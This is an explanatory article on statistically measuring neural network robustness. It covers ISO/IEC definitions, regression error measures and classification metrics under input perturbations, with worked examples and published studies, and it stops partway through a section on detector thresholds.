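# Statistical measures of neural network robustness: regression error, classification performance and contrastive comparison

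## What does it mean to measure a neural network's robustness statistically?

A neural network's robustness is its ability to keep performing well under conditions its developers did not plan for. A network that reads handwriting may make more mistakes on a smudged page, and a speech recogniser may make more on an accent that was rare in its training data. Measuring robustness statistically means running the network on samples of such conditions and calculating how much worse its results get.

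A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to the total and passes the result on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a large set of examples. After that the weights usually stay fixed, and the network is a function *f* that maps an input *x* to an output *f(x)*. In classification, the output is a class, such as "crack" or "no crack" predicted from the pixels of a photograph. In regression, it is a number, such as tomorrow's temperature predicted from today's weather readings.

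Developers measure how well *f* works on a test set, a collection of inputs not used in training, usually with the true answers attached. Clean data are test data that represent normal conditions. A perturbation is a specified change to an input, and its severity is its strength on a stated scale, such as the radius of a blur or the spread of added noise. An annex to *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers perturbations of sound and of images, including noise, brightening, rotation, atmospheric turbulence and blur. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses "perturbation" in a broader sense that includes genuine data that differ locally from the training data and might lead to a wrong prediction. The narrower sense is easier to work with because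 the tester knows what changed and by how much.

Which perturbations matter depends on the domain of use, the range of inputs the network is meant to handle. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft third part of the same series covering statistical methods, suggests describing a domain by attributes and their limits. In its speech example, developers build a recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background chatter and a cheap microphone are unusual conditions inside that domain, while Austrian German lies outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers can still be worthwhile, since buyers may want to know how the system would perform in Austria.

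### Which performance, and which circumstances?

In the 2021 report, ISO/IEC defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under ...". According to a note, the report deals mainly with circumstances related to the input data, though the definition is broad enough to include hardware failure.

Nobody can measure robustness if it means maintaining "performance" under "any circumstances", because the list of circumstances is endless and "performance" has no unit. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness assessment under the EU's AI Act, splits the problem into robustness *of what* and robustness *to what*. Someone has to specify which aspect of performance should hold steady and which changes it should withstand.

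Whether a network looks robust can depend heavily on how its performance is measured. Suppose a network inspects 1,000 photographs of concrete, 50 of which show a crack. On the clean photographs it finds 45 of the 50 cracks and raises 10 false alarms, so 985 of its 1,000 answers are right. When a tester adds haze to every photograph, it finds only 25 cracks and raises 5 false alarms, so 970 answers are right. The network looks robust if measured by accuracy, which falls only from 98.5% to 97.0%, but useless if measured by the share of cracks found, which falls from 90% to 50%. The choice of what change to test matters as much, because the same network might perform just as well on slightly brightened photographs as on clean ones.

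ISO/IEC's example of a goal that fails is that a network should be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. It fails because a network could meet it fully or not at all, depending on which such inputs the tester picks.

The basic calculation is the performance drop, which is performance on clean data minus performance on perturbed data, by the same measure. For an error measure, where larger is worse, the order of subtraction reverses. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, defines robustness more generally as a measurement of the difference between *E(S)* and *E(δ(S))*, where *S* is the system, *δ(S)* is the system after some perturbation, and *E* is a score for how well it does. The perturbation *δ* may act on the data, the learning program or the underlying software framework.

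### Statistics, proof and field trials

ISO/IEC divides methods of assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods run the network on specified data sets and compute reproducible measures. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds over a whole domain, for instance that brightening an image up to a given limit never changes the predicted class. Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. One example is a field trial, in which people try the system in the situations it is meant for. Because a field trial involves judgement, repeating it may give a different result.

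*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the same scheme but describes formal methods as measuring performance against sets of fixed metrics. This description loses the distinction between a measurement, which covers only the inputs tested, and a proof, which also covers untested inputs.

Proof is preferable where it is available, but networks take inputs with very many dimensions, and ISO/IEC notes that formal analysis usually needs approximations to handle them. Testing every input may not be feasible either, because there may be far too many or the domain of use may be too open to define, as the British standards body BSI observes. That leaves sampling, which can explore widely and find actual failures but cannot show that none exist. ISO/IEC treats the families of methods as complementary, each giving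 partial indicators, and expects evaluators to combine them.

### The four ingredients of a statistical assessment

A statistical assessment, as ISO/IEC sets it out, needs four things.

1. **Test data.** The data should span the input conditions that matter for the application. They may come from real measurements or from simulation, from noisy recordings that the developers left out of training, or from a different but equivalent source. There is no general method for deciding whether a data set is relevant, and the choice often rests on human judgement. A different test set can give a different result for the same network.
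2. **A setting of the model.** The network under test should be the one that will run. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to fit a network onto a small device, a step called quantisation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* warns that even slight changes to the weights at this stage can harm behaviour. In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC extends the concern to a change of arithmetic and to the order in which the hardware evaluates numerical expressions.
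3. **A measure of performance.** Some measures are irrelevant or misleading for a given task, as accuracy was for the cracks.
4. **A rule for the decision.** The evaluator sets one or more thresholds and applies a statistical test to decide whether the network meets them. How strict the thresholds should be varies from case to case.

For the concrete inspector, a complete specification might include the 1,000 photographs, both clean and with haze of a stated density; the network, with its weights rounded for the drone that will carry it; the share of cracks found, as the measure; and a limit of five percentage points on the drop in that share. Each cracked photograph counts for two percentage points, so chance results on a few of them could decide whether the network passes. The fourth ingredient therefore includes a statistical test as well as a threshold.

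### Two words with other meanings

In the ISO/IEC documents, "interpolation" means regression. ISO/IEC writes "interpolation/regression" once, in the introduction to the 2021 report, and afterwards mostly uses "interpolation" alone. Machine-learning researchers often use "interpolation" to mean that a network fits its training data exactly, whether it does classification or regression.

"Contrastive" has a similar problem. Contrastive learning is a training method that adjusts a network so that related inputs get similar internal representations and unrelated inputs get dissimilar ones. A contrastive measure compares an already trained network's behaviour under two conditions, regardless of the training method.

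### Still correct, or still the same?

Saying that a network "copes with haze" can mean that its answers are still correct, or that they are the same as before the haze was added. To check that they are correct, the tester needs the true answer for every photograph, which may mean paying an engineer to look at each one. The tester can check whether the answers have changed with only the network and the photographs, by comparing *f(x)* with *f(x′)*, where *x′* is the hazy version of *x*.

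The 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines stability as the ability to "produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". This definition does not require the output to be correct, which *On the robustness and security of Artificial Intelligence systems* raises as a limit of any definition built on unchanged results. In the concrete example, a network that outputs "no crack" for every photograph is perfectly stable under haze or any other perturbation and gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, but it never finds a crack.

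The converse also happens. Suppose a network finds 45 of the 50 cracks on clean photographs and 45 on hazy ones, but misses five entirely different cracks in each set, while its answers on the uncracked concrete do not change. The share of cracks found does not drop, but ten answers have changed, which would matter to an engineer who relies on repeated inspections of one bridge.

*Machine Learning Testing* includes both ideas. Its general definition compares scores, as above. Its definition of local adversarial robustness applies to a single input *x* and requires the output to stay the same for every altered input within a set distance of *x*.

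For a network that predicts numbers, requiring exactly the same output after a perturbation is too strict, because a temperature forecast that moves from 18.30 to 18.31 degrees is not a failure. The ISO/IEC draft uses the word "sensitivity" for the looser requirement that outputs stay within a set range. Some perturbations also change the right answer. A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a digit reader that still outputs "6" is stable but wrong. A stability test therefore makes sense only where the tester has reason to believe that the perturbation doesn't change the true answer. That belief is itself a claim about true answers, though it takes much less work to establish than labelling every input.

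### Comparing sets and comparing pairs

Any contrastive measure needs data for two conditions, and there are two ways to arrange them.

In a set-level contrast, the tester compares performance on two data sets, one normal and one changed. For example, a tester could run the German recogniser on recordings from Germany and from Austria, then calculate the difference between the two error rates. The ISO/IEC draft lets the two sets differ in size and source, so long as the main difference between them is the property under test. That condition can be hard to meet. If the Austrian recordings were also made on older telephones, part of the difference in error rate is due to the telephones.

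In an instance-level contrast, the tester compares outputs on pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test. The draft calls these "minimal pairs", a term from linguistics. In one of its examples, the tester simulates a typing error by swapping a character in a sentence with its neighbour, then checks whether the output changes. Nothing else differs between the two sentences, so any change in the output is caused by the typing error. This method requires that someone can make or find such pairs. A program can add typing errors to a million sentences in minutes, but it is much less clear what the Austrian counterpart of a recording from Hamburg would be.

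The two arrangements correspond roughly to the two questions. With separate sets, the tester can compare only performance, because the inputs in one set are not matched to inputs in the other. This comparison normally requires true answers for both sets. With pairs, the tester can check whether the network's outputs stay the same without knowing the true answers. If the true answers are known, the tester can also use the same pairs to measure the drop in performance.

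Some changes alter the mix of inputs in a set without altering any individual input. The ISO/IEC draft describes a speech system intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers that ends up with 80% men. If the system gets 95% of men's utterances right and 85% of women's (invented figures), overall accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, even though the system is no more accurate for women than before.

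### The measures in the 2021 report

The table lists the measures that ISO/IEC names in the 2021 report, with a rough description of each.

| Task | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Root mean square error | Square root of the average squared error |
| Regression | Maximum error | Largest single error on the test set |
| Regression | Actual/predicted correlation | How closely predictions rise and fall with the true values |
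| Classification | Confusion matrix and basic rates | Counts of each true class against each predicted class, and ratios of those counts |
| Classification | Precision–recall curve | Share of alarms that are right against share of real cases found, as the alarm threshold moves |
| Classification | Receiver operating characteristic | Share of real cases found against rate of false alarms, as the threshold moves |
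| Classification | Area under curve | Such a curve condensed to one number |
| Classification | Lift | How much richer in real cases the network's selection is than a random one |
| Classification | Balanced accuracy | Average of the accuracies within each class |
| Classification | Micro and macro average | Averages that count every case equally or every class equally |
| Classification | Matthews correlation coefficient | Correlation between true and predicted classes |
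| Other | Hinge loss | Penalty for scores on the wrong side of the decision boundary, or too near it |
| Other | Cohen's kappa | Agreement with the true classes beyond what chance would produce |

Each of these measures scores one network on one data set, so none of them measures robustness by itself. A root mean square error of two degrees on disturbed data means little without the error on clean data for comparison. Contrastive measures make that comparison, and ISO/IEC covers them in a single short clause after several pages on classification.

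GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian adoption of the report, reproduces its reference list, which shows where the measures come from. The list includes a general introduction to receiver operating characteristics, work by a meteorological group on checking weather forecasts, and B. W. Matthews's 1975 comparison of the predicted and observed structure of a protein. Scientists used several of these measures long before anyone tested neural networks on blurred photographs. Any weaknesses the measures have on clean data also affect the drop in performance calculated from them.

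## How is the error of a network that predicts numbers measured under disturbance?

A network that predicts numbers is almost never exactly right, so a tester measures how far off it is instead of counting mistakes. For each input *i* in a test set of *n* inputs, let *yᵢ* be the true value and *ŷᵢ* the network's prediction. The error is *eᵢ* = *ŷᵢ* − *yᵢ*, which is positive when the prediction is too high. The true values normally stay the same when the tester perturbs the inputs. Four measures condense the errors into a single number:

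- Root mean square error (RMSE) = √( Σ*eᵢ*² / *n* )
- Mean absolute error (MAE) = Σ|*eᵢ*| / *n*
- Maximum error = the largest |*eᵢ*| in the test set
- Actual/predicted correlation, *r* = Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)(*ŷᵢ* − *m*) / √( Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)² · Σ(*ŷᵢ* − *m*)² ), where *ȳ* is the mean of the true values and *m* is the mean of the predictions

MAE is missing from the regression measures that ISO/IEC lists in the 2021 report, although researchers use it widely.

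RMSE and MAE depend only on the sizes of the errors, so neither shows whether the predictions are too high or too low, or which inputs had the largest errors. The maximum error depends on a single input. Correlation doesn't change when a constant is added to every prediction or when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number, so a network that predicts double the true value for every input has a perfect correlation of 1.

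### Three disturbances with the same RMSE

In this invented example, the true values are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the network predicts all five exactly on clean data. Three different disturbances produce the same RMSE.

| Disturbance | Predictions | RMSE | MAE | Maximum error | Correlation | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: constant shift | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | +5 |
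| B: one large miss | 10, 20, 30, 40, 38.82 | 5 | 2.24 | 11.18 | 0.96 | −2.24 |
| C: alternating errors | 15, 15, 35, 35, 55 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.94 | +1 |

An engineer could correct the constant shift by subtracting 5 from every prediction. The large miss leaves the other four predictions exact but falls on the highest value, which would be the worst place for it if the network were forecasting floods. The alternating errors are harder to correct because the network now predicts 15 for both 10 and 20, and no later correction to the predictions can separate the two.

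Splitting the mean squared error (MSE, which is RMSE before taking the square root) helps to tell these cases apart. Let *b* be the mean error, or bias. Each error is then *b* plus a deviation from *b*. Squaring this sum and averaging over the test set gives

MSE = *b*² + variance of the errors,

because the deviations average to zero and the cross term disappears. All three disturbances have an MSE of 25. It splits into 25 + 0 for the constant shift, 5 + 20 for the large miss and 1 + 24 for the alternating errors. (The bias in the last case is not zero only because there are three positive errors and two negative ones.) Statisticians also use "bias-variance decomposition" for how predictions vary when someone retrains a model on new data. The variance here is across test inputs, for one trained network.

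The split clearly shows the constant shift but barely separates the large miss from the alternating errors, since 20 and 24 are close. The maximum error does separate them, so a tester who reports RMSE, mean error and maximum error together can distinguish all three cases.

### Outliers

Earth scientists have long argued over whether to report RMSE or MAE. Willmott and Matsuura argued in 2005 that RMSE is a misleading indicator of average error. Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, accepted some of their concerns but disagreed that researchers should avoid RMSE. Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, calls the choice a false dichotomy. RMSE is optimal for errors that follow a normal distribution, and MAE for those that follow a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common. For errors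 with other distributions, other measures do better than both.

The two are linked by an identity that *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, a paper on ocean forecasts, sets out:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors.

For the large miss above, this is 25 = 5 + 20. For the constant shift and the alternating errors, it is 25 = 25 + 0, because every error has the same size. The gap between RMSE and MAE therefore shows how much the errors vary in size.

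This matters for robustness because a disturbance can change the distribution of the errors. Suppose instead that the network was off by 2.24 on every clean input, so that RMSE and MAE were both 2.24. Disturbance B then makes four predictions exact and the fifth wrong by 11.18. The network looks perfectly robust by MAE, which is still 2.24, but RMSE has more than doubled. Hodson's criterion is hard to apply here because a measure that suits the clean errors may not suit the perturbed ones.

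Maximum error is the measure most sensitive to outliers, and it tends to grow simply because the tester runs more tests. A compromise is to average the error over the worst part of the test set. PiML's *Robustness*, a documentation page for a toolbox that diagnoses models of tabular data, describes a test that selects the 30% of samples with the largest absolute errors and then perturbs them. These samples have a larger error than the full test set even without noise, so the useful comparison is between their perturbed and clean errors.

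### A bound on the error under random noise

When the perturbation is random, the error is random too, and a single run may be lucky. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, deal with this by asking for a bound that the error stays under with a chosen probability. They start from the mean squared error with Gaussian noise *ε* added to the inputs of a trained network NN:

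MSE_ε = (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − NN(*xᵢ* + *ε*))².

The noise has mean zero, and its standard deviation is *σ* times the standard deviation of the input feature. So *σ* = 0.1 means noise a tenth as wide as the natural spread of the data. The network is *θ*-robust at significance *α* if *θ* is the smallest number for which

P(MSE_ε ≤ *θ*) ≥ 1 − *α*.

A smaller *θ* means a more robust network. Levene and Harris set *α* to 0.05 and approximate *θ* by Monte Carlo simulation. In the simplest version, a tester adds fresh noise to the inputs, calculates the mean squared error, repeats this many times and takes the value that 95% of the results do not exceed. The method needs only the network's outputs, not its weights.

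The 95% refers to draws of noise, not to new inputs. *θ* limits the average error over the data set, so individual predictions may be much further off. If each input gets its own independent noise, this average varies less from draw to draw as the data set grows. On a large test set, *θ* would then be close to the average error across the noisy runs and add little information.

Levene and Harris tried the method on five data sets. Two are regression tasks with one input and 31 data points each. The network predicts US cancer deaths per 100,000 people from the calendar year, for 1990 to 2020, in one task and flu vaccination rates from an index in the other. The remaining three are classification tasks: heart disease, breast cancer, and 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. For these they replaced MSE with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted class probabilities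 and the right answer. They raised *σ* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Where there were several numeric features, they perturbed each value with probability 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They did not perturb categorical features such as gender.

Plotting *θ* divided by the clean MSE against *σ* gives what Levene and Harris call a robustness curve. A height of 2 means that the bound is twice the clean error. They fitted each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve often used for growth:

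*f*(*σ*) = *d* + (*a* − *d*) · exp(−exp(−*b*(*σ* − *c*))).

Here *d* is the floor, *a* is the ceiling, *c* is the point of steepest growth and *b* controls the steepness. The curve fits every data set closely, with *R*² (the share of the variation it accounts for) above 0.99. The paper then defines an index for ranking the data sets. The index rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1 in height, then measures how much of the range of *σ* one curve spends below each of the others.

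| Data set | *σ* at which the bound doubles | Robustness index (higher = more robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | not reached (1.94 times clean error at *σ* = 1) | 0.28 |
| MNIST | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The two columns order the networks very differently. The cancer-death network ranks as the most robust of the five, yet its bound doubles at less noise than any other network's. At *σ* = 1 its fitted curve is about 94 times the clean MSE, equivalent to an RMSE of about 31 deaths per 100,000, compared with 3.2 on clean data. The heart-disease network, whose bound never doubles, ranks fourth. This happens because rescaling removes the height of the curves and leaves only their shape, and the cancer-death curve rises mostly late in the noise range. Its fitted ceiling of 242 times the clean error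 also lies well beyond the noise levels tested. The doubling point is a much better measure of how much noise harms a network, and Levene and Harris recommend it as the threshold for the regression sets.

The regression results are a proof of concept, as Levene and Harris acknowledge. Their 31 data points were too few to hold any back, so they tested each network on the points it had learned from. The networks have about 2,200 adjustable weights, in layers of 64 and 32 units. A clean error measured this way is likely to be too low. The curves plot error as a multiple of the clean error, so they are likely to be too high.

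### Forecasting with faulty sensors

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger regression test on forecasting networks. It used four real data sets: air pollution in Beijing, the power of a wind turbine, readings from an electricity transformer, and traffic at 862 motorway sensors. Each network received 96 hours of readings and forecast the next 6 or 96 hours. The team corrupted the input readings with one of eight simulated faults. For example, a sensor might drift by up to 0.75 standard deviations, produce a single spike of up to 7.5 standard deviations, freeze at its last value or lose data. They drew the severity at random between zero and the maximum, used 10,000 test windows per data set, and divided the MSE with faults by the clean MSE. A ratio of 2 means the fault doubles the squared error. The figures below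 are each network's highest ratio across the eight faults.

On the transformer data, the recurrent network GRU had the smallest ratio, 1.064, compared with 1.251 for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster. But GRU's MSE was 0.664 on clean data and 0.707 under its worst fault, while DLinear's was 0.548 under its worst fault. Choosing by the ratio would therefore favor GRU, even though its error was larger in both conditions.

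The Beijing results show that robustness can vary greatly between training runs even when the clean error barely changes. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST, a transformer-based forecaster, three times with different random seeds. The clean MSEs were 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but the ratios were 1.376, 3.460 and 1.347. Each run included a search over training settings, and in the second run the search picked a wider network with a higher learning rate. Single spikes raised this network's error most, while Gaussian noise was the worst fault for the other two.

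All of these figures come from squared error, so they do not show whether a fault shifts the forecasts or scatters them. That would be useful to know for RevIN, a technique that rescales each sensor's history by its own mean and standard deviation and reverses the scaling on the forecast. RevIN lowered the average clean error on the transformer and traffic data but raised the degradation ratio on all four data sets. Windmann and colleagues suggest that a drifting or frozen sensor distorts the mean and standard deviation, which then set the level of the forecast. If so, part of the damage should resemble disturbance A and appear in the bias term. They propose analyzing the errors more closely as a next step.

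Error under disturbance can also be compared with the error of a forecast that does not use the disturbed inputs. Hu and Ai (2026), in *Exogenous Dropout*, tested electricity-price forecasters that use extra inputs alongside the price history. When those inputs were noisy, misaligned in time or missing, four established models had errors 32–62% higher than that of forecasting from the price history alone. Dropping the extra inputs would therefore have given better forecasts, which a ratio to the clean error does not show. Randomly withholding the extra inputs during training brought one of the models to within 3% of the history-only error under Gaussian noise.

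Error does not always increase with noise, although Levene and Harris expect it to, and a Gompertz curve fitted to growing error can only rise. *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026) reports two exceptions from a synthetic forecasting benchmark. As the noise scale rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the error of one forecaster, Informer, peaked at medium noise and then fell, and the error of another, Crossformer, fell throughout. Testing only at a single high severity would have missed Informer's worst results. The slope of such a curve is a poor measure of robustness, and the paper instead compares networks at each noise level separately.

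### Units and relative error

RMSE and MAE have the same units as the prediction, which makes them easy to interpret but hard to compare across tasks. For example, an RMSE of 3.2 deaths per 100,000 can't be compared with one of 3.6 percentage points. Dividing by the clean error, as in the studies above, removes the units, but the ratio then depends on how small the clean error was. In the three-disturbance example, the clean error was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

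Another option is to divide each error by the true value. This is common in depth estimation, where a network predicts from one photograph how far away each pixel is. *A Systematic Literature Review on Deep Learning-based Depth Estimation in Computer Vision* (2025) reports that RMSE is still the most used of 29 measures in that field, with 18.18% of uses, followed by absolute relative error with 16.78%. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) defines absolute relative error, in the notation used here, as the average of |*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*|/*yᵢ*. An error of 5 metres counts for 50% at a distance of 10 metres and for 10% at 50 metres. The constant shift in the example has an absolute relative error of 22.8% and the large miss only 4.5%, although their RMSE is the same. Relative error suits distances, which have a natural zero, but it makes little sense for temperatures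 in Celsius and is undefined when the true temperature is zero degrees.

The same paper defines a scale-invariant RMSE, which takes the differences between the logarithms of the predicted and true depths and subtracts their average before squaring. Doubling every predicted depth leaves this measure unchanged. That is reasonable when a single photograph does not reveal the absolute scale, but a robot that has to stop before a wall needs the absolute distance.

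Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, applied absolute relative error to nine depth networks. They generated 38 three-dimensional scenes by computer and altered them in 12 ways, such as changing the lighting, swapping materials or rotating the camera, which gave 13,693 variations. For each network they calculated the average error and an instability score, the variance of the error across the altered versions of a scene. DepthPro had the lowest average error (1.24, against 1.40 for UniDepthV2), but UniDepthV2 was slightly more stable, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.30. When the camera rolled, the gap in stability widened to 0.32 for UniDepthV2 against 0.50 for DepthPro, although their average errors were almost equal (1.71 and 1.70).

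Before calculating error, Nugent and colleagues scale each predicted depth map to fit the true depths as closely as possible, and in some settings they also shift it. This is standard practice in the field, but it keeps some failures from appearing in the results. Scaling and shifting would reduce the RMSE of disturbance A from 5 to 0, but that of the alternating errors only to 4.6.

### When the perturbation should change the answer

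PiML's noise test compares predictions on perturbed inputs with the original true values, assuming that the noise does not change those values. In the toolbox's worked example, a model predicts bicycle rentals, and one of the perturbed features is the hour of the day. Whether the assumption holds depends on what the noise represents. If a faulty clock recorded 8 o'clock as 10 o'clock, the true number of rentals is still the one for 8 o'clock, and any extra error is a real failure of the model. If the noise represents an actual change of hour, the true number of rentals changes too, so the assumption fails.

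A perturbation that looks small can still be large enough to change the true answer. For features with a few extreme values, PiML can add noise to a feature's rank instead of its value. In its example, a shift of 0.12 on a rank scale from 0 to 1 turns a value of 3 into 40. The shift is modest compared with the rest of the data, but it would probably change the true answer in at least some cases.

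The problem is serious for the cancer-death data. The standard deviation of the years 1990 to 2020 is about 9 years, so at *σ* = 1 a typical perturbation moves the input by most of a decade, and even the doubling point corresponds to about half a year. Cancer mortality changes over a decade, so a network that had learned the trend perfectly would show a rising curve, while one that predicted the same rate for every year would show a flat one. For the flu data, it is unclear what the input represents. Levene and Harris describe it as a temporal index, but their reference list describes the data as rates for 31 countries in a single year. If the index numbers the countries, the noise swaps one country for another.

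Windmann and colleagues avoid the difficulty by corrupting only the past data. A broken sensor does not alter the weather, so the true future values stay the same. Nugent and colleagues can handle changes to the scene itself because the program that draws each scene also supplies its true depths. They could change lighting and materials drastically because neither affects depth. Rotating an object changes its depths, so they kept the rotations small and measured the error against the new depths.

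In forecasting, noise can also get into the true values, because today's noisy reading is the target of yesterday's forecast. *SynTSBench* (2025), a benchmark built on artificial signals, therefore scores twelve forecasters against both the noisy observations and the underlying signal. In its most extreme setting, the noise has ten times the power of the signal. If the noise in the observations has variance *s*² and is independent of the forecast, the expected MSE against the observations equals the MSE against the signal plus *s*². For example, if *s*² is 100 and two forecasters have MSEs of 1 and 4 against the signal (invented figures), they score about 101 and 104 against the observations. The second then appears only 3% worse, although its squared error against the signal is four times as large.

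## What do the different classification measures show when inputs are disturbed?

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so its errors have no size to average. The errors are either false positives or false negatives, and a disturbance often increases one kind while reducing the other. Classification measures differ mainly in how they weigh the two.

With two classes, the positive class is the one the network is meant to detect, such as cracks, tumours or forged images, and everything else is negative. A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes. True positives (TP) are positives that the network flags, and false negatives (FN) are positives that it misses. False positives (FP) are negatives that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are negatives that it does not flag.

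Take an invented test of 1,000 items, 100 of them positive.

| Data | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| Perturbed | 30 | 70 | 5 | 895 |

These counts are enough to calculate nine common measures.

| Measure | Formula | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Recall, or sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.30 |
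| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.950 | 0.994 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Lift | precision / share of positives | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 0.875 | 0.647 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)) | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) | 0.675 | 0.41 |

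Whether the network appears to have got worse depends on the measure. As with the hazy photographs of concrete, accuracy hardly changes, here because 40 fewer false alarms nearly offset 50 more misses. Precision and lift improve because the network now raises 35 alarms instead of 125 and a larger share of them are correct. Someone who only follows up the alarms would think the network had become more reliable and would not see the 70 positives it missed.

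F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. It leaves out true negatives. MCC is the correlation *r* used for regression, computed between the true and predicted classes coded as 0 and 1.

Kappa subtracts *pₑ*, the agreement expected by chance. On clean data the network flags 12.5% of items and 10% are positive, so by chance the predicted and true labels would both be positive for 1.25% of items and both negative for 78.75%, which makes *pₑ* 0.80. On perturbed data the network flags only 3.5%, and *pₑ* rises to 0.872. Kappa therefore falls much further than accuracy, because labelling nearly every item negative would produce most of that accuracy.

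MCC falls less than balanced accuracy when both are on a scale where guessing scores 0. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) defines two quantities that help to explain why. Informedness is recall + specificity − 1, which is balanced accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0. Markedness is precision + negative predictive value − 1, where negative predictive value is the share of "negative" answers that are right. When MCC is positive, it is the geometric mean of the two. In the example, informedness falls from 0.75 to 0.29, but markedness rises from 0.62 to 0.78, which limits the fall in MCC. If the largest allowed drop were 0.2, the network would fail by balanced accuracy, F1 and kappa but narrowly pass by MCC.

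### More than two classes

With several classes, a tester can treat each class in turn as the positive one and average the results. A macro average gives every class equal weight, while a micro average adds up the counts first, so every item has equal weight.

When each item has exactly one true and one predicted class, micro-averaged recall, precision and F1 all equal accuracy. Macro-averaged recall is balanced accuracy. In the example, micro F1 falls from 0.935 to 0.925 and macro F1 from 0.84 to 0.70.

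The gap between the drops in micro and macro recall grows when the affected class is rarer. Suppose an inspection network sorts 1,000 photographs into 900 of intact concrete, 90 of cracks and 10 of exposed steel. If it recognises all ten photographs of steel without haze but none with it, and its other results stay the same, micro recall drops by one percentage point and macro recall by 33. But the macro figure is based on very little evidence, since each photograph of steel changes it by more than three points.

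### Scores and thresholds

Most classifiers score each item and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Each threshold gives a different confusion matrix. Across all thresholds, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity), and the precision–recall curve plots precision against recall.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks higher than a randomly chosen negative example, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* explains. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

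Suppose three positives score 4, 3 and 1, four negatives score 2, −1, −2 and −4, and the threshold is 0. The network finds all three positives and raises one false alarm. The positive has the higher score in 11 of the 12 pairs of a positive and a negative, so AUC is 11/12, or 0.92. If a perturbation lowers every score by 3.5, the positives score 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, and the network finds only one of them. If it lowers every score by 5 instead, the network finds none, but AUC is still 0.92 in both cases.

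If a disturbance lowers every score by the same amount *c*, the difference between a positive's score *s* and a negative's score *u* does not change. Every pair keeps its order, so the ROC curve stays the same, and so does the precision–recall curve if the share of positives is unchanged. But applying threshold *t* to the lowered scores is the same as applying *t* + *c* to the original ones, so the network moves to a lower point on the same ROC curve. The two confusion matrices in the 1,000-item example could be two points on a single ROC curve, one with a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a recall of 0.80, the other with a false-positive rate of 0.006 and a recall of 0.30.

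Some robustness studies rely on AUC alone. *Beyond Semantic Priors* (2026), a paper on detecting deepfakes, measures robustness as the change in AUC divided by the original AUC, so values closer to zero indicate greater robustness. A detector whose scores all dropped by 5, as in the example above, would get zero, the best possible result.

Hinge loss responds when every score shifts by the same amount. For a score *s* and a true class *y* coded as +1 or −1, it is max(0, 1 − *ys*), so an item has zero loss only if its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. In the seven-item example, the average loss rises from 0.43 to 0.79 when every score drops by 3.5. The loss can also rise before an item is misclassified. If a positive item's score falls from 1 to 0.1, the item is still classified correctly, but its loss rises from 0 to 0.9. However, doubling all the scores changes the loss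 without changing any decisions, so hinge loss is a poor way to compare networks whose scores have different scales.

### Should the threshold stay fixed?

Scores do shift in practice. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, examined detectors that separate real photographs from generated ones. One detector, CNNSpot, was trained on fakes from a single generator, ProGAN. Its scores were lower overall for fakes from newer generators such as Midjourney, and it tended to classify them as real.

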